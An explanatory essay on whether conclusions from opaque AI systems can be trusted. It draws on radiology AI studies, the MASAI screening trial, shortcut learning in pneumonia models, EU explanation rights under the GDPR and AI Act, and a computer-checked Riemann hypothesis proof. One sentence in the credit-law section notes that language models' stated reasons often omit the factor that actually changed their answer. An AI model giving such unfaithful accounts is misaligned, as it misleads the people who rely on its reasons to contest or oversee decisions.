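Doctors, courts and mathematicians often accept conclusions without knowing everything that produced them. Hospitals test how often a tool is right, courts demand reasons for decisions, and mathematicians check proofs. AI systems now produce conclusions in all three fields, and none of these checks requires a full explanation of how the systems work.

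### Radiologists and tools that give no reasons

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, describe how managers at a large US hospital assessed five AI tools for reading medical images. One tool outlined brain tumours, one estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, one picked out urgent chest images, and two looked for breast cancer. All five had high published accuracy, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them on its own images. The brain tumour tool, which had won an international competition, included half the scalp in its outline.

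The managers, most of whom were practising radiologists, began to ask about the "ground truth", the answers developers had used to train and test the tools. Much of it consisted of other radiologists' opinions. Radiologists often disagree with each other, and when estimating bone age they may even disagree with their own earlier readings. For one of the breast tools, the radiologists who supplied the answers had not looked at patients' earlier mammograms, which would count as malpractice in ordinary work.

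Lebovitz and colleagues call the recorded answers "know-what" and the practices by which experts reach them "know-how", and conclude that the tools had learned only the know-what. Their study is good evidence that a high score against experts' answers can mislead a buyer, but weaker evidence that the tools failed for lack of tacit skill. Earlier mammograms, for example, are information that developers could give to a network. The hospital also judged the tools mainly against its own radiologists' opinions, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been the radiologists'. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues point out in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (2026) that comparisons between AI and experts typically ignore uncertainty in the experts' answers. If two equally good radiologists agree on 80% of cases, a tool that agrees with one of them on 80% may be as good as the other.

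In a second study at the same hospital, *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed how radiologists used AI tools in their daily work to diagnose lung and breast cancer and assess bone age. The lung and breast tools marked places on an image but gave no reasons. Radiologists had to form their own opinion before looking at the marks, and in most of the cases observed, the tool's results differed from that opinion.

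The lung radiologists regularly took the marks into account. They zoomed in on each one, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. When one of them saw three marks he had not expected, he accepted two and rejected the third. The breast radiologists saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. They usually glanced at the marks and dismissed them, partly because the tool marked so much harmless tissue. In the breast and bone age departments, radiologists either ignored the tools' results or accepted them without much reflection.

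The lung tool explained its results no better than the breast tool did, but its users treated each mark as a reason to look again and could often settle the question from what they saw. One radiologist, for example, was confident that a nodule was benign because it measured three millimetres, the same as five years earlier. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that designers should let doctors understand how a model reaches its recommendations, so that they can engage with it critically. The lung department shows that doctors can do this to some extent without that understanding, if they have the time and a way to check.

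However, the researchers did not follow the patients, so they could not tell whether the lung radiologists' final diagnoses were better. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which seeing an AI system's predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but seeing contextual information about the patient did.

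### A randomised trial of breast screening

In the MASAI trial in Sweden, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two breast-screening groups between 2021 and 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI program gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest.

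*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim results for the first 80,033 women screened for cancer with or without AI. With AI, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings. But finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some would never have caused harm.

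The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The table gives the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026).

| Measure | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
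| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of all the cancers that screening found:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper end was just below the limit of 1.20. The reduction could be due to chance. The increase in sensitivity probably was not, but sensitivity counts every cancer found at screening as a success, including any that would have stayed harmless. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those that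 had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which is reassuring because harmless cancers are more common among the non-invasive ones.

The trial tested the program together with radiologists, so it does not show that the program could work alone. But it is strong evidence that using the program this way is at least about as safe as standard reading, and getting that evidence did not require anyone to explain the program's risk scores.

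### London's case for relying on accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that evidence of accuracy can justify using a medical system that nobody can explain. Doctors already prescribe treatments on this basis. They used aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they still do not fully understand how lithium stabilises mood.

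Convincing explanations in medicine have also often been wrong. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign that a patient may die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. In 1989, a trial of two of these drugs found that patients taking either one died more often than patients taking a placebo.

London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce and verify it. Requiring explanations could harm patients if explainable systems are less accurate. In support, London cites Aristotle's remark about the success of experienced doctors.

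The argument works well against a general ban on opaque systems, but the comparison with drugs is imperfect. An aspirin tablet is the same chemical in every hospital, whereas a network's inputs may change when a hospital buys a new scanner or updates its software. A trial of a network is therefore weaker evidence of how it will perform elsewhere. London wants developers to validate a system for the particular task it will perform, and does not claim that any good score is enough. But it can be hard to know which differences between the test and the clinic matter.

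### Good scores that rested on the wrong cue

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues published a study of neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained one network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, about 34% of which showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, about 1% of which did. Its AUC was 0.93 on new images from the same two places but fell to 0.82 on images from Indiana University.

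The network could have scored well on images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health without examining anyone's lungs. Zech and colleagues showed that a network could tell which of the two an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show disease than every National Institutes of Health image would have had an AUC of 0.86. This doesn't prove that the network used nothing else, but it shows that a high score can be weak evidence that a system detects disease.

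Testing at another hospital exposed that problem, but it might not have exposed the one that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. In the 1990s, a research team trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a simpler statistical method. But another system, which produced readable rules from the same data, had learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

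The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die was true of the data, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care and the extra care lowered their risk. A doctor who followed the rule and sent them home would have taken that care away. The team realised that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and chose not to use the network on patients.

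This case challenges London's argument more than the chest X-rays do. The network's predictions were correct, and they might have stayed correct at any hospital that treated asthma the same way. The network also roughly met Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting intuition. Researchers found the danger because they could read a rule and knew enough medicine to distrust it. London could reply that a trial in which doctors acted on the predictions would have revealed the problem. That is true, but the evidence might have been the deaths of patients with asthma.

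Testing has improved since these studies. Developers now often test their systems at hospitals that supplied none of the training data, and some judge them by later outcomes instead of radiologists' opinions. In MASAI, researchers compared randomly assigned women within the same screening programme and waited to see who developed cancer, so recognising the hospital could not have produced good results for the AI group. The trial also tested the program in use, so the results would have included harm from acting on a misleading pattern, at least if that harm showed up as missed cancers.

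Success in one setting does not guarantee success in the next. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The system detected 54.1% of the cancers that doctors had diagnosed within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each image. Researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The new data differed so much from the old that the researchers had to change the score at which the system flags a case. They could see that the change was needed without knowing how the system works, though someone who knew might have predicted it.

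### What the EU Court of Justice required

A patient can benefit from an accurate diagnosis without knowing how anyone reached it. But someone a company has turned down may want to contest the decision, and to do that she needs to know what it was based on.

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet assessed her creditworthiness automatically. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this, and the court responsible for enforcing the ruling asked the EU's highest court what the company had to do.

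The EU court answered in February 2025, in case C-203/22. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the judgment, sets out the main requirements:

- The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how.
- Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it.
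- It may be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.
- If the company says that the information contains trade secrets, it must give them to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible reason invented afterwards. The explanation must be faithful but need not be complete. A general description of the procedure would not be enough either. If the company said only that it considers age, address and payment history, the customer would not know how these affected her result.

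A company can meet part of this standard even if its system is opaque. Suppose a network rejects a woman who has moved house three times in two years. The company can run the network again with one move instead of three and see whether she passes. This test doesn't require looking inside the network, and auditors run the same kind of experiment on language models.

This method also has limits. If the company changes her age but not the number of years she has worked, it may be testing a person who could not exist. If it changes one item at a time, it may miss two that matter only in combination. The Court suggests that such information may be appropriate, but it does not say that a list of these results would always count as a description of the principles applied.

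### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation. Under Article 86, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, a person can ask the deployer (the organisation that used the AI system) for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that rely on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, if they have legal or similarly significant effects and she thinks they have harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk.

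Before the Act was adopted, an AlgoSoc commentary questioned how much this right would add if the GDPR already contained one, but concluded that it could still be useful. The GDPR's right mainly covers decisions that a machine makes alone, while Article 86 also applies when a bank employee makes the decision based on a system's output.

The right in Article 86 of the AI Act seems to apply already, but before December 2027 a person may have trouble showing that a system legally counts as high-risk. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk. Article 86 belongs to a different chapter, as the European Commission's *Article 86* shows, and that chapter was not postponed.

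Most patients will not be able to use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act, because it covers only systems listed in Annex III. AI that reads mammograms would normally count as a medical device, and the law firm Reed Smith explains that medical devices come under a different annex, whose rules apply from August 2028.

Suppose a bank tells an applicant that a system gave her 480 points, that the bank requires 500, and that an employee followed the system's recommendation. This accurately describes the system's role, and the score is arguably the main element of the decision. But the bank has not explained how her data produced the score, which the GDPR would require for an automated decision. Article 86 does not specify whether the bank must explain this, and a bank that bought the system from another company may not know how the score was produced. The European consumer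 organisation BEUC (2026) argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The score alone would not, because the applicant could not tell whether it was based on a mistake, such as counting a debt she had already paid.

Neither law has a special rule for the reasons language models give. A bank that passed on those reasons without testing them would risk giving a false explanation, because models often leave out the factor that changed their answer.

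### Whether machines face a double standard

Bank employees and judges may also leave out what really influenced them. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that it is therefore a double standard to demand more of machines than of people. Their argument has three main steps:

1. People who decide on loans or bail rely partly on impressions and hunches they cannot report, and they often invent reasons afterwards.
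2. Other people nevertheless accept a few sentences of reasons from them, and do not ask to inspect their brains.
3. Reasons of the same kind should therefore be enough from a machine, without a description of its internal workings.

They support a legal right to an explanation, but object to requiring an unrealistic kind of explanation. In 2018, a UK House of Lords committee proposed that regulators should be able to insist on more transparent AI in some fields, even if it was less accurate. If the human decision-makers in those fields are just as opaque, such a rule could reduce accuracy while adding little transparency.

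*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) examines the evidence for this view. In one experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then secretly handed people the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

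Software that explains opaque systems also has to infer the reasons. The best-known example, LIME, makes small changes to an input, records how the network's output responds, and fits a simple formula that holds only for similar inputs:

output ≈ w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are features of the input, such as a patient's symptoms, and the w's are weights. LIME reports the features with the largest weights, so its explanation of a diagnosis might be "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu". The network does not use this formula. LIME produces a plausible account without access to the network's process, much like Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders.

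Peters accepts that people often misreport their reasons, but argues that giving a reason also affects the person who gives it. Suppose a manager says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. This commits her to caring about experience, and other people can hold her to it. She is therefore more likely to apply the same standard to the next applicant, which makes her stated reason a better guide to what she will do. LIME's explanation has no such effect on the network, which will process the next patient's data just as it would have without the explanation. People who are used to human reasons may wrongly expect the network's later outputs to be consistent with LIME's explanations.

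Experimental evidence supports the claim that giving a reason can change what a person thinks, even if the reason was false when they gave it. In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered people's answers to a political questionnaire and asked them to explain the altered answers. Many did, and their attitudes then moved towards the views they had just defended.

But Peters's reply does not help the rejected applicant. If the manager turned her down because of her age, the explanation she was given is still false, however consistently the manager treats later applicants. The reply shows that human reasons can help predict future decisions, but not that they reliably explain past ones, and the Dun & Bradstreet customer wanted a past decision explained. Peters claims only that this predictive value sometimes makes human decisions more transparent than a machine's.

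The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, whom Peters discusses, argues that institutional rules and outside checks can make up for the limits of individual judges. A judge's written reasons may leave out what led her to the decision, but a higher court can decide whether those reasons support the result, and in many legal systems later judges have to follow them. Lawyers can rely on the reasons without knowing whether they describe the judge's thinking.

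Peters had in mind separate explanation systems such as LIME. When a language model states a reason, however, that reason becomes part of its input for the rest of the conversation, so it can influence later answers. This influence normally ends with the conversation. But a company could record the model's stated criteria, include them in the model's instructions for every later case, and test whether its decisions follow them. If its decisions did follow them, the model would have something like the manager's commitment.

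Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that developers should use models that people can understand from the start, and that these are not always less accurate than opaque ones. Where such a model performs as well, there is little reason to accept an opaque system and a doubtful explanation of it. For tasks such as reading mammograms, however, nobody has yet found an understandable model that is as accurate as the best neural networks.

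Zerilli has since proposed that a machine's explanations should let people predict its decisions at least as accurately as human decision-makers' explanations let people predict human decisions. This standard could make part of the dispute testable. Researchers have measured how much language models' explanations help with prediction, but to apply the standard they would need to run the same test on judges and loan officers.

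### A proof that computers have checked

Mathematicians can judge a proof without knowing anything about its author. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as a sum:

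ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers for which the sum itself does not settle on a value. The hypothesis says that, apart from the negative even numbers, every point at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. One consequence is that the number of primes up to x, written π(x), always stays close to a smooth estimate called li(x). For every x from 2,657 upwards:

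|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 8π

For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate is about 78,628. The difference is about 130, which is within the formula's limit of about 550.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions, basic assumptions and earlier results. People still have to check that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that nobody has slipped in an extra assumption, but this requires reading only a tiny part of the text. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November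 2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed by computer both this proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November.

A person who read the original at ten seconds a line, for 40 hours a week, would need more than 20 years. The shorter version would take about five weeks. But even a reader who verified every line might not learn why the hypothesis is true. A much simpler theorem shows how this can happen:

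1 + 2 + 3 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2. One proof starts by checking that the formula is correct for n = 1. If it is correct for some number k, then adding k + 1 to k(k + 1)/2 gives (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, so it is also correct for k + 1, and therefore for every positive whole number. Another proof is to write the sum forwards, then backwards underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so twice the sum is n(n + 1). Both proofs are complete and easy to check, but most people find that only the second shows them where the formula comes from.

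Stating a proof, checking it and explaining its result are therefore separate achievements. The 17 million lines state every step, or give Lean enough to fill it in, and computers have checked them all. They explain the result only if someone can find a few ideas in them that make it intelligible. Mathematicians faced the same situation in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Some mathematicians were dissatisfied because nobody could check the cases by hand. A computer-checked version in 2005 removed the remaining doubts about correctness but did not make the cases any more illuminating.

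The AI mammography program shows no steps behind its risk scores, and the breast screening trial checked its results only on average, so any particular score could still be wrong. In contrast, every step of the Lean proof can be checked, so accepting the theorem does not require trusting Claude, whereas readers who accepted Ramanujan's unproved formulas had to trust him.

The proof also does not show how it was found. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude may have had a sense of which steps were worth trying that neither it nor anyone else could put into words. If so, an opaque skill produced a result that others can check, as with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

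People can also use the theorem without understanding it. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that Alpöge's proof also covers a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. This wider result guarantees that a method of recognising prime numbers, which Gary Miller published in 1976, always gives the right answer. To test a number n, a computer repeats a short calculation with every whole number from 2 up to 2(ln n)², which means about 106,000 repetitions for a 100-digit number. Until November 2026, the guarantee depended on an unproved hypothesis about the Dirichlet L-functions. Programmers can now rely on it without reading the proof.

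A mathematician who hopes to prove a similar result for other functions needs to know which ideas in the proof might work elsewhere. Lean can list every earlier result the proof depends on, but the list does not distinguish those few ideas from the thousands of routine steps.
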